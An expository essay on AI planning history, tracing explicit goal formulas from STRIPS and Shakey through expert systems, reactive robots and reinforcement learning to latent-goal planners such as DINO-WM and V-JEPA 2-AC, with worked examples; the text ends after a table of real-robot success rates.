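# Whether explicit goals can be kept when world models are learned

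## What did an explicit goal let people see in a hand-built planner?

Planning, one of the oldest ways to make an artificial agent choose its actions, means predicting the results of possible actions and choosing a sequence whose predicted outcome satisfies a goal. In the planning systems of the late 1960s and 1970s, people wrote the facts about the agent's surroundings, the rules for what each action changes, and the goal by hand. The goal was a short formula that anyone with access to the program could read or replace. Hand-written facts and rules took a lot of work to produce, and much of the field has since turned to agents that learn from data to predict the results of their actions. Whether explicit goals are worth keeping in these newer agents depends partly on what they gave people in the older ones, where anyone could check each part by reading it.

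An explicit goal is one that a system stores separately and consults when it chooses actions. People enter it in a designated part of the architecture called the goal slot. The agent's world model predicts what will follow from its actions, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome satisfies the goal. Where a system keeps these parts separate, a person can change the goal without changing the world model or the planner.

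The standard early case is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, written for a mobile robot called Shakey. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) defines a planning problem by an initial description of the world, a set of operators (the actions, with their conditions and effects) and a goal formula. It uses "world model" to mean a description of a single situation. In the wider sense given above, the world model also includes the operators, since a prediction needs both.

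### A block-stacking problem

Planning researchers have long explained their methods with toy blocks, which has made systems easier to compare, according to Tate's *A Review of Knowledge-Based Planning Techniques*. In Fikes and Nilsson's own examples, a robot pushes boxes together and moves from room to room, but their method works unchanged on blocks. Suppose that two blocks, A and B, stand side by side on a table, with an empty robot hand above them. Five facts describe the situation: OnTable(A), OnTable(B), Clear(A), Clear(B) and HandEmpty. "Clear" means that nothing rests on the block. Names for properties or relations, such as OnTable and Clear, are called predicates.

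The hand has two actions. Their rules come from *4 Op-blocks world*, a standard description of the blocks problem from a planning competition held in 2000.

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | Clear(x), OnTable(x), HandEmpty | Clear(x), OnTable(x), HandEmpty | Holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | Holding(x), Clear(y) | Holding(x), Clear(y) | On(x, y), Clear(x), HandEmpty |

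Any fact that an action does not delete stays true. The method depends on this convention because otherwise the programmer would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

Now put On(A,B) in the goal slot. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the five facts and fails, since none of them puts A on B. It treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the present situation and the goal, and looks for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue. The action stack(A, B) adds On(A,B). Its conditions, Holding(A) and Clear(B), become a subgoal. Clear(B) is already true and Holding(A) is not, so the search repeats itself one level down and finds pick-up(A), which adds Holding(A). The conditions of pick-up(A) all hold at the start. The program can now run the two actions forward on paper:

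| Moment | Facts in the model |
|---|---|
| Start | OnTable(A), OnTable(B), Clear(A), Clear(B), HandEmpty |
| After pick-up(A) | Holding(A), OnTable(B), Clear(B) |
| After stack(A, B) | On(A,B), OnTable(B), Clear(A), HandEmpty |

The goal follows from the last line, and the plan is pick-up(A), stack(A, B).

Changing the goal from On(A,B) to On(B,A) and running the program again produces the plan pick-up(B), stack(B, A). The starting facts, action rules and search procedure stay the same. Fikes and Nilsson did the equivalent on a larger scale with STRIPS. They described a set of rooms off a corridor, with three boxes and a light switch, and gave the program three different goals: the switch is on, the boxes are together, and the robot is at a certain spot in another room. Using the same description and operators each time, STRIPS found plans of six, four and five actions respectively, each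 in 66 to 123 seconds of computer time.

Later systems called belief-desire-intention agents kept the stored goal and added to it. Such an agent has beliefs about its situation, desires or goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, describe the goals as the motivational part of the agent and the plans as the means. Rao (1996) observes that working systems tend to store all three attitudes as data structures, so a programmer can still find a goal in memory and print it. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe one such system, OASIS, which was then on trial for air-traffic management at Sydney airport. In an invented example, an agent in charge of one arriving aircraft might store the goal Landed(Flight12, 10:05) and keep it while switching plans as its beliefs about the wind change. Winikoff, Padgham and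 colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, distinguish a goal's declarative aspect, which is a description of the state sought, from its procedural aspect, which is a set of plans for reaching that state. Some agent languages keep only the plans and count the goal as achieved once a plan has run, which leaves no description of the outcome to read.

### Where the meaning came from

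STRIPS would have produced the same plan if someone had renamed the predicate "On" to "Q7" throughout the program, because nothing in the letters "On" ties them to blocks. In an early technical note, *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) write the task of pushing a box to place b as a formula which requires that some u is a box and is at b. They add only that the predicates have "the obvious interpretation". The interpretation was obvious because one team had chosen the predicates, written the rules that add and delete them, and written the programs that entered them into the model from the robot's camera.

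The predicate BLOCKED in the Shakey robot system shows how this worked. *Research and Applications* (Raphael, Duda and colleagues, 1971) describes a planned experiment in which a person types an English order to use box 2 to block a certain door. A language program turns the order into the goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), where DPDPCLK is the door and RCLK is the room with the clock on the wall. The planner's rule for the action BLOCK deletes the fact that the door is unblocked and adds the fact that it is blocked. The routine that drives the robot pushes the box to a spot in front of the door and then makes the same change in the model. When the robot meets an unexpected box in front of another door, a vision routine computes the box's size and position, names it BOX3 and records that door as blocked. So a person who wondered what the goal meant could read a few named pieces of code and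 talk to the people who wrote them.

In the same experiment, the separate goal also helps with replanning. When the unexpected box spoils the robot's plan, the program that supervises execution searches for another way to satisfy the same goal formula. It finds a route through a different room, and BOX2 still ends up at the door the person named.

The team also decided what a goal could be about by choosing the world model's ontology, the set of things and states it could represent. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints their choices: doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot, each with its own short list of basic predicates. An object had a type, name, position, room, shape and radius. It had no colour or weight, so nobody could order the robot to fetch the heavy box until somebody added a predicate for heaviness and a way to detect it. The designers called their list for objects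 "purposely incomplete" and meant to extend it as experiments required. They also arranged the world to suit the list. For the early vision programs, they used unmarked boxes and wedges painted red, grey or white, and a floor with no pattern that the camera could detect.

### How good were these goals?

Four properties matter to people who want to rely on an explicit goal. The goal is readable if people can tell what satisfies it, editable if changing it changes behaviour as intended, stable if it keeps its meaning over time, and complete if nothing else steers the system. STRIPS and Shakey have these properties to different degrees.

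A STRIPS goal was about as readable as a statement about the model can be. On(A,B) is true in some listed states and false in the rest, and a theorem prover can determine which. Shakey's operators could also type a command at a terminal to get every fact in the model that matched a pattern, so they could check whether the model counted a goal as satisfied. They could not tell from the model whether it was right about the room. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that the state after an action often differed from the state the planner expected. The supervising program compared the facts it needed with the facts in the model, but it made no allowance for sensor error. The lecture notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* report that on the robot's 1969 version, which did not monitor execution, almost every plan of any length failed at some point because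 of wheel slippage, measurement errors or similar problems.

Unlike slippage, which tends to show, a wrongly connected symbol may go unnoticed. In rooms whose contents the model listed as known, Shakey's object-finding routine recorded the box it saw under the name of the nearest box already on the list. Suppose a visitor had left a similar box in the clock room. The routine could have recorded the visitor's box as BOX2, and the robot could then have pushed the wrong box to the door and ended with a model in which the goal was satisfied. Reading the goal slot would not have revealed the mistake, because the formula would have been unchanged. The weak point of hand-built goals was that a symbol could be clear on paper but wrongly attached to the sensors. Still, a programmer could have found and corrected the fault, because it would have been in a particular routine with a stated assumption.

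Editing the goal worked well inside the ontology, as the three goals on one room plan show. In the blocks example, even an impossible edit is fairly harmless. If someone asks for On(A,B) and On(B,A) together, the rules produce no state in which both hold, so the search finds no plan. But a good plan did not guarantee the intended behaviour. STRIPS solved the light-switch problem by having the robot climb on a box, and Fikes and Nilsson mention in a footnote that the real robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches. The edit had its proper effect on the planner, but the operators included actions the robot could not perform.

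The hand-built planner has its best record on stability, because very little in it changed by itself. BLOCKED kept its meaning until a person rewrote an operator or a vision routine. The exception is that Shakey learned from successful plans. It stored them in a general form, with blanks in place of particular boxes and rooms, and later used them as single large actions. Raphael and colleagues found that if a stored plan pushes one object to one place and then another object to another place, and both object blanks are filled with the same box, the plan predicts that the box will be in two places at once. Nobody had changed the word AT or any goal, yet a goal could now be satisfied in the model by a situation that cannot exist. The team added a condition to the stored plan, that the first object's place carries over only if the two objects are different. They could make this repair because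 the stored plan was itself a table of readable facts. This sort of error is a much larger worry in planners that learn their action rules from scratch.

Judged strictly, STRIPS and Shakey did worst on completeness, because much besides the goal steered the robot. It stopped when a touch sensor met an obstacle, unless a program overrode the reflex, and it backed six inches away from anything immovable, a reflex that no program could override. The routine for unblocking a door preferred to push the box to the far side of it. The route-finder chose the path with the fewest straight legs even where a shorter one existed. The search procedure also affected plans. In the light-switch solution, the robot climbs onto the box, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch and climbs up again to use it. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the wasted climb to their search following one line of attack deeply before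 considering others. None of this appears in the goal formula, and a person who had read only BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2) would not have guessed it. A person who had the rest of the program could have listed these preferences, because somebody on the team had written each one down on purpose or could trace it to a line of code.

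## Did researchers give up explicit goals, or only hand-built world models?

The hand-written code that made Shakey's behaviour traceable took a lot of work to produce. In the 1980s a growing number of researchers came to doubt that agents built this way would work outside small, tidy domains, and over the following decades much of the field moved to systems that learn. Many of those systems also lack a goal formula. One explanation is that the hand-built world models caused the problems, and explicit goals disappeared only because they were part of the same programs. If that is right, explicit goals could return once a machine learns its own world model. Most of the critics' reasons at the time fit this explanation, but a few critics objected to the goals themselves.

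### The cost of writing knowledge down

The best records of how much work it takes to write knowledge by hand come from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually stored as if-then rules, to problems such as diagnosis. Companies paid for these systems, and someone recorded the hours spent building them. Most expert systems did not plan, so they are evidence about hand-written knowledge in general and only indirectly about action rules like those of STRIPS.

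In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) describes PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 cases with an expert and drew out 55 rules, none of which appeared in a textbook. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses matched the expert's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity ratings had to match. The work took under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. That is little effort, but the rules covered only one area of medicine, and each new area would need its own expert and rules. Feigenbaum adds that experts know more than they realize, so a second person has to draw the knowledge out case by case. He called acquiring this knowledge the "bottleneck problem" in building useful systems, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became a term in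 the field.

His group's remedy was to let a program learn the rules. Their DENDRAL system worked out a molecule's structure using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and records the fragments. DENDRAL generated candidate structures, predicted the spectrum each would produce, and ranked them by how well the prediction fit the measurement. It made these predictions using rules, supplied by chemists, about which bonds break. A second program, META-DENDRAL, learned rules of the same form from the spectra of known molecules. It interpreted each data point as a possible break, searched from very general rules towards more specific ones supported by positive evidence, then merged and corrected the remaining rules in light of counterexamples. Experts judged the learned rules excellent for one family of ringed molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked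 out.

This remedy does not change how users state what they want. A chemist still asked DENDRAL for structures that fit a given spectrum and could still require or forbid particular groups of atoms. Feigenbaum describes the field's long-range aim as a machine that people can tell what they want done, leaving it to work out how. On that view, the stated goal is worth keeping, and the bottleneck is the knowledge needed to reach it.

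*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) traces the growth of R1, later named XCON, which checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out how the parts fitted together. Maintaining it took more work than building the first version. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts, and over 50 person-years of further effort brought it to about 3,500 rules. Around half of the added rules refined knowledge already in the system, and about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer. The remaining 15 percent or so extended the task, for instance to laying out cables. People who wanted something new from XCON therefore also had to write rules for it, so the effort can't all be neatly assigned to building the model, as if changing the goal took none. The system was still a success. It configured over 97 percent of the orders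 for one line of computers and, by the company's account, repaid its development cost every few months.

Critics often called such systems brittle, meaning that they worked well on the cases their builders had in mind and failed badly just outside them. According to Bobrow and colleagues, one reason is that the rules in a typical expert system concern a single task and often don't state when they stop being valid. The medical program Mycin, for example, links symptoms to infections with no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it has little basis for detecting when a rule does not apply to a patient. People manage such cases with common sense, which Bobrow and colleagues considered a "tar pit" for system builders.

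The goals in the same systems drew far fewer complaints. Pride, an expert system for designing the paper path inside copiers, stored a plan made of goals. Each goal had methods for reaching it and constraints on the result, such as a requirement that one roller be at least 1.2 times as wide as its partner. A display showed engineers which goals had succeeded, failed or stalled, and let them edit a goal and run it again. This was about as close as commercial software of the period came to an editable goal. But Bobrow and colleagues expected some design criteria and design knowledge to be missing at every stage, so Pride's goals were never a full account of what made a good design.

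Some founders of expert-system companies met in 2018 to discuss why their industry had declined, and the transcript appears in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America. The man told him that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Feigenbaum also said that maintaining Digital's configuration system cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because the products kept changing. Others blamed weak managers, tools that customers could not use, the lack of standards, and computing departments that would not allow unfamiliar software on their machines. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter on the industry, thought there had never been much of a market, but several founders disagreed.

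When the moderator asked why businesses had failed, no one at the meeting named explicit goals as a cause. This is weak evidence, since nobody had a reason to bring up goals. But if goals had regularly added expense, some of these people would have paid it.

### Why logic did not make the model cheaper

Expert systems relied on rules of thumb. Some researchers hoped, more ambitiously, to write down everyday knowledge once, in logic, and let any program deduce what it needed. They ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

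In ordinary logic, nothing follows about facts that an action's description does not mention, so a complete description must also state what each action leaves unchanged. With two blocks, there are nine possible facts: each block may be on the table, clear, in the hand or on the other block, and the hand may be empty. There are four actions, since the hand can pick up either block or stack either one on the other. Picking up a block changes four facts and leaves five unchanged, while stacking changes five and leaves four unchanged. The description therefore needs 18 further statements of the form "this stays as it was". With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the number approaches 100,000.

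STRIPS avoided these statements with its convention that undeleted facts stay true. The convention gives the right answer only if the action's rule lists every effect. If a robot pushes a box with a cup on it, the rule for pushing must also move the cup and whatever is in it. Attempts to express the convention in logic ran into another problem. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. Their logic assumed by default that facts persist unless something forces a change. This default allowed the expected outcome, in which the person dies, but also one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person lives. Each outcome contains one break in persistence, so the default gave no reason to prefer the expected one.

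McDermott then turned against the whole programme in "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in 1987 with replies from other researchers. Reichgelt (1987) notes that McDermott had once held the position he was attacking. In his reply, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) identifies the target as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and largely agrees with the attack. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, complain that McDermott does not go far enough. The logicist side also had doubts about its own work. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), from the files of John McCarthy, a founder of the logical approach, describes a leading attempt to axiomatise everyday physics as on the wrong track, and concedes that there is no obvious general framework to replace it.

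All of this concerns how to represent the world and draw conclusions about it. Goals are involved only because STRIPS used a theorem prover to check them. A planner that keeps a plain list of facts can look up On(A,B) without a theorem prover, so someone could accept everything McDermott said about deduction and still store goals.

### Planning is hard even with a perfect model

Even with an exact world model, a planner would still have to find a plan, and the number of possible situations doubles with every fact that can be true or false. Twenty such facts allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion.

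In 1987 David Chapman proved several discouraging results about this search. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, say the results apply to both the operations a planner performs on half-finished plans and the spaces it has to search, and that they get worse quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. One result concerns planners that leave the order of some steps open for a while. Such a planner must repeatedly check whether a fact is certain to hold at a given point, whichever order it finally picks. This check is fast for simple actions like pick-up and stack. Once the effects of an action depend on the situation, it becomes NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

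Tom Bylander proved a few years later that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One difficulty is that the shortest plan can be very long. For example, if twenty switches represent the digits of a binary number and the available actions can only increase that number by one, going from all switches off to all switches on takes 1,048,575 actions.

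Simpler goals would not have made the search easier. A programmer can replace any goal made of several facts with the single fact Done, and add one action that requires all those facts and makes Done true. The search is then as hard as before, even though the goal is a single fact. It would be just as hard with a learned model of the same structure, so the difficulty of search was a reason to retreat from planning whether the model was hand-built or learned.

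These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. With the usual extra actions for unstacking a block and putting it down, a program can solve any block-stacking problem by placing every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method needs at most two moves per block, although finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. The complexity results therefore better explain why researchers lost confidence in general-purpose planners than why a planner failed on a particular task.

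An agent can also avoid the search by having its responses worked out in advance, but that has a drawback too. According to Chapman, who wrote a reply, the researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected that a "universal plan", which prescribes an action for every possible situation, is infeasible because it grows exponentially. Ginsberg extended the objection to Pengi, a program that Chapman had designed with Philip Agre to act without any plan.

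### The critics who did object to goals

Pengi belongs to a line of work that abandoned planning more thoroughly than the builders of expert systems did. Agre groups it with the robots Rodney Brooks was building at MIT from the mid-1980s. Agre writes that in both, the order an observer sees in the behaviour emerges from continual interaction with the surroundings rather than from a plan.

Brooks went furthest of these critics. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that ran side by side and could override one another. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that a robot needs neither an internal model, when it can look at the world again, nor explicit goals for a central process to choose among. Its purposes are implicit in the layers. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans. One behaviour steered it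 towards table-like shapes and another centred it on can-like shapes. The arm reached out when the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. The robot stored no statement that it should hold a can. To make it fetch cups, a builder would have had to change the can detector and possibly the arm and hand behaviours.

At least one leading critic gave up explicit goals on purpose, arguing that robots of this kind could do without them. He did not claim that goals were hard to write, or that a goal made a robot with a good model perform worse.

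Agre and Chapman's position is more mixed. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one situation, no cube lines up with the bee, but the penguin can kick one cube so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, and then kick it again. A planner would store four steps and carry them out in order, but Pengi stores no such list and runs no simulation. At each moment, its visual system looks for useful arrangements of cubes and bees, and a network of simple logic circuits picks the next move. Agre and Chapman still say the program has "particular concrete goals", including killing certain bees and winning. These goals exist only in the wiring, so a user cannot change them, although an observer can list them.

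Much of Agre and Chapman's argument is against plans that dictate each action, and parts of it fit well with explicit goals. They imagine someone about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen, who then sees a pen on a desk just outside. A robot that stores only the steps "go through the door, pick up the pen" will walk past the desk. If it also stores the goal of having a pen, it has a reason to stop. Agre and Chapman do not draw this conclusion, but the example gives a reason not to rely on the plan alone, and no reason to avoid storing the goal.

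Agre and Chapman's objection to symbols also applies to explicit goals. To achieve ON(A,B), a planner has to know which objects in front of it are A and B. They observe that this would be easy if every object had a bar code, but that telling apart suitcases at an airport or cars in a car park takes work and can draw on almost any kind of knowledge. They regard this difficulty as normal outside the laboratory, though it looks like a programming fault when Shakey, in a room with three boxes, records one box under another's name.

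Agre and Chapman found the same dependence on circumstances when they taped people playing arcade games together. A player who hears "Turn left!" usually does not turn left at once, because the opening may be further on or there may be a monster to shoot first. If the only sensible turn is to the right, the player may assume that the speaker misspoke and go right without comment. In all these cases the instruction counts as carried out. An explicit goal could likewise be legible and still depend on a great deal of shared understanding to pick out the right outcome, which makes readability harder to achieve than a formula suggests. Agre and Chapman concluded that agents should interpret instructions skillfully, not that instructions should be abolished. They expected that a harder version of the game would require Pengi to consult a plan, perhaps one in ordinary language.

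The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related case about people in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which opens by contrasting two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to wind, waves and stars along the way. This navigator cannot describe the course but can point to the destination at any moment, and so has an explicit goal without a plan or model on paper.

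Elsewhere Suchman makes a stronger criticism of goals, arguing that people often do not know precisely beforehand what state they want to bring about. They come upon a state they like and afterwards treat it as what they had been aiming at. She also doubts that anyone could write out all the background that makes an action intelligible. She cites an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to record everything the participants in a short conversation had understood. The more precision he demanded, the more there was to write, and the students gave up. If she is right, a goal written in advance will often omit things its author would have wanted on reflection. That is more a reason to expect the goal slot to be incomplete and let people revise it as they go than a reason to remove it.

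### What the successors kept

If explicit goals were themselves a burden, programmers should have dropped them even where a world model was easy to obtain. Chess is the clearest test because its rules fit on a page and give the exact result of every move. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used hand-written rules and a largely hand-designed scoring of positions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its scoring by playing against itself. Yet both programs contain the rules of chess and a written test for checkmate, and both apply that test while searching for a move. Planners with stated goals also stayed in use in other domains that people could describe accurately, such as the scheduling of scientific instruments on a Space Shuttle flight in 1997.

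During search, AlphaZero applies the written test only to lines that reach the end of the game. Most lines stop long before that, and there the program relies on a neural network's estimate of who will win. If someone reversed the test so that the checkmated player wins, the search would apply the new rule wherever it reached the end of a game. Everywhere else, the network would still rate highly the positions that are good in ordinary chess, until further training corrected it. The goal is still explicit and readable, but changing it alone no longer changes the behaviour as intended.

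Optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best way to steer a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, has always had a written objective in the form of a cost function. Take a water tank and let *x* be the distance of the water level from its target. At each step the controller adds an adjustment *u*, so the model is

x(next) = x + u.

Suppose the engineer wants to keep the level near the target without large adjustments, and sets the penalty for each step to x² + 2u². The rule that minimises the total penalty is u = −x/2, which halves the error at every step. If the engineer penalises adjustments more heavily, using x² + 6u², the best rule is u = −x/3.

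An engineer can work out such a rule beforehand and install only the rule. The controller may still store the target level as a separate number, but the weighting of error against effort is built into the factor of one half, and no one could recover the cost function from that factor alone. Other controllers keep the model and the cost function and solve the problem again at every step, so a new weighting takes effect immediately. Both kinds start from a written objective, but only the second kind still contains the full objective when it acts.

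Model-free reinforcement learning goes further in the same direction. In this method an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, a number that the designer's program hands out, and it learns no world model. A standard version, Q-learning, keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step the agent moves that value part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

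where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Consider a corridor of five squares with a reward of 1 for entering square 5, where the trial ends. With γ = 0.9, enough practice produces these values:

| Square | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
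| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The trained agent takes the action with the higher value, so it always steps right. If the designer moves the reward to square 1 without retraining it, the agent still walks to square 5, because it chooses actions from the table without checking the reward. A planner with a map of the corridor and the goal of being in square 1 would turn round immediately.

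The reward is as explicit as a STRIPS goal, because someone wrote it and anyone can read it, but it is used during training. The trained policy, the rule that turns situations into actions, doesn't have to contain it. Someone with the table of values and a map of the corridor can calculate the reward, but someone with only the policy "always step right" can't tell whether the designer rewarded reaching square 5, leaving square 1, or simply moving right.

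This loss follows from the missing model. To consult a goal while acting, an agent needs predicted outcomes to evaluate, and a model-free agent makes no predictions of that kind. Its designers could keep the objective only by using it during training, when real outcomes were available.

### How far the explanation holds

Nobody can isolate the effect of abandoning hand-built models from these histories, because computers also became much faster, data sets grew, funding came and went, and researchers took up different tasks. The comparison also favours explicit goals, because checkmate and a water level are unusually easy to write down. Nobody has written a usable formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a cat, so people who train image classifiers provide labelled examples instead. In tasks like that, the goal was as hard to build by hand as the model, and learning replaced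 hand-building for both.

Chess programmers kept the goal through a complete change of method, so a stored goal is not always a handicap. For planning agents, most of the evidence suggests that the hand-built model was the main reason for the retreat, with search as an independent second reason. But goals were also at issue. Brooks rejected them deliberately, though mostly as unnecessary, and Agre and Chapman found a real fault in the link between a goal's symbols and the things they stand for. A learned world model removes the need to write action rules by hand, but it repairs that link only if the learning also connects the goal to the right things in the world.

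## How is a goal given to a planner that has learned its world model?

A planner that has learned its world model cannot take a formula such as On(A,B) as its goal, because nobody has given it a predicate called "On". Its world model represents each situation as a latent state, a list of numbers learned in training with no meanings assigned by a person. The goal must also be converted into a list of numbers before the planner can compare it with a prediction. The most direct way is to give the system a picture of the outcome. For example, a person photographs a cup standing on a plate, a learned network converts the photograph into a latent state, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that state.

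### From a picture to an action

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a planner of this kind for simulated tasks such as steering through mazes and pushing blocks. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used a similar planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control real robot arms. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presented one small enough to fit on a single graphics processor.

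All of these planners have an encoder E and a predictor P. The encoder turns an image into a latent state, which has 192 numbers in LeWorldModel and about 360,000 in V-JEPA 2-AC. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Researchers train the predictor on recordings of agents acting. Each training step adjusts the network so that its prediction, made from one frame and the action that followed, comes closer to the encoding of the next frame. The recordings contain no rewards or task labels, so nobody has to choose a goal until the system is in use.

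When someone supplies a goal image, the system computes

z₀ = E(current image)

z_g = E(goal image)

z_(t+1) = P(z_t, a_t) for each action a_t in a candidate plan

J = ‖z_H − z_g‖²

Here H is the number of steps the system predicts ahead, and J is the cost. To get J, the system subtracts the goal's list of numbers from the final predicted list, squares each difference and adds up the squares. V-JEPA 2-AC adds up the absolute values of the differences instead.

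The planner still has to find a plan with a low J. All three systems use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the predictor and computes its J. It keeps the few sequences with the lowest J and draws the next batch from a distribution with the same average and spread. After a set number of rounds, the average of the best sequences becomes the plan.

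As a toy example of one round, suppose a latent state has two numbers, the current image encodes to (0, 0), and the predictor has learned to add each action to the state. The planner looks two steps ahead, draws five candidates and keeps two.

| Candidate | First action | Second action | Predicted end | J if the goal is (2, 1) | J if the goal is (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 |
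| B | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 9 | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 5 | 8 |
| E | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 10 | 1 |

With the goal at (2, 1), the method keeps A and B. Their first actions average (0.5, 0.5) and their second actions average (1, 0). A plan made of those averages would end at (1.5, 0.5) with a cost of 0.5, which is lower than either candidate's. The next round draws five new candidates around this plan. Suppose the best two average (0.8, 0.6) followed by (1.1, 0.3), and this new plan is predicted to end at (1.9, 0.9) with a cost of 0.02. If the search stops there, the robot carries out only the first action, (0.8, 0.6), and the camera takes a new picture. If something slipped and the new picture encodes to (0.6, 0.6), the next search starts from that state, with the goal still at (2, 1).

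The last column of the table shows the results for a different goal image, one that encodes to (−1, 1). The same candidates rank differently, so the method keeps C and E, and the search moves the other way without any retraining. Swapping the goal image is the learned planner's counterpart to replacing On(A,B) with On(B,A) in STRIPS.

The real searches are larger. Maes and colleagues draw 300 candidates per round, keep 30, and run up to 30 rounds. Their system carries out all 25 small actions in its plan before planning again, while V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action. In a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall, Zhou and colleagues measured 74 percent success when the agent followed its first plan to the end and 96 percent when it replanned.

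The search method also affects what the agent does. A planner can use the networks to calculate which small change to the actions would lower J fastest, make that change, and repeat. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on a block-pushing task called Push-T, without replanning, it succeeded 28 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the cross-entropy method. The goal image, cost formula and world model were the same in both cases, so inspecting the goal slot would not have revealed the difference. The search procedure was also responsible for STRIPS's wasted climb onto the box.

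### What people write and what training supplies

A goal image is one of several ways to give the planner its goal. They differ in how much of the goal a person writes and how much is learned in training.

| In the slot | People supply | Training supplies | To change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | A picture and a distance formula | The encoder and predictor | Show another picture |
| Predicted reward | The reward rule used in training | The encoder, the predictor and a network that estimates reward | Change the rule and train again |
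| Sentence | The words, and examples that pair sentences with pictures | The encoder, the predictor and a network that turns words into a goal latent state | Type another sentence |
| Written cost | A rule that scores predicted states | The encoder, the predictor and anything needed to read the rule's terms from a latent state | Rewrite the rule |

When the goal is an image, people write little beyond a one-line distance formula, which is the same for every task. The encoder largely determines what counts as close to the goal, so its origin matters. Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, a network that others had trained on a very large collection of images, and left it unchanged while they trained the predictor. DINOv2 produces a separate description of each of 196 patches of an image. On 50 pairs of starting points and goals per task, the planner succeeded 98 percent of the time in a maze and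 90 percent on Push-T, where both a T-shaped block and the object pushing it have to end up where the goal image shows them. When the team replaced the patch descriptions with DINOv2's single summary of the whole image, success on Push-T fell to 44 percent. The goal images and the formula were the same, but the summary had lost much of the spatial detail needed for the task.

Maes and colleagues train the encoder together with the predictor. Unlike a frozen encoder, one trained this way can learn to make prediction easy by giving every image the same latent state. Prediction would then be perfect, but J would be zero for every plan, and every goal image would count as achieved before the robot had moved. To prevent this collapse, the team adds a second term to the training objective, which spreads the latent states of different images into a bell-shaped distribution. Their planner does better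 than DINO-WM on Push-T and on a task with a jointed arm, slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse in a very simple two-room world. It also plans up to 48 times faster. The goals in these tests were fairly close. In the two-room world, for example, each goal image came from 25 steps after the starting point in the same recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it.

### Goal images on a real robot

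The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC are more demanding because they took place outside a simulator. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm's successful and failed attempts. They installed the system on arms of the same type, each with one ordinary camera, in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and collected no further data there.

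Assran and colleagues compared their system with Octo, a network that maps the current image and a goal image directly to actions. Octo also takes a goal as input, but it has no world model and does no search. It had already been trained to imitate more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the same collection of arm recordings they had used for their predictor. Each system had ten attempts per task in each laboratory, with objects and starting positions varied, and the figures are averages over both laboratories.

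| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
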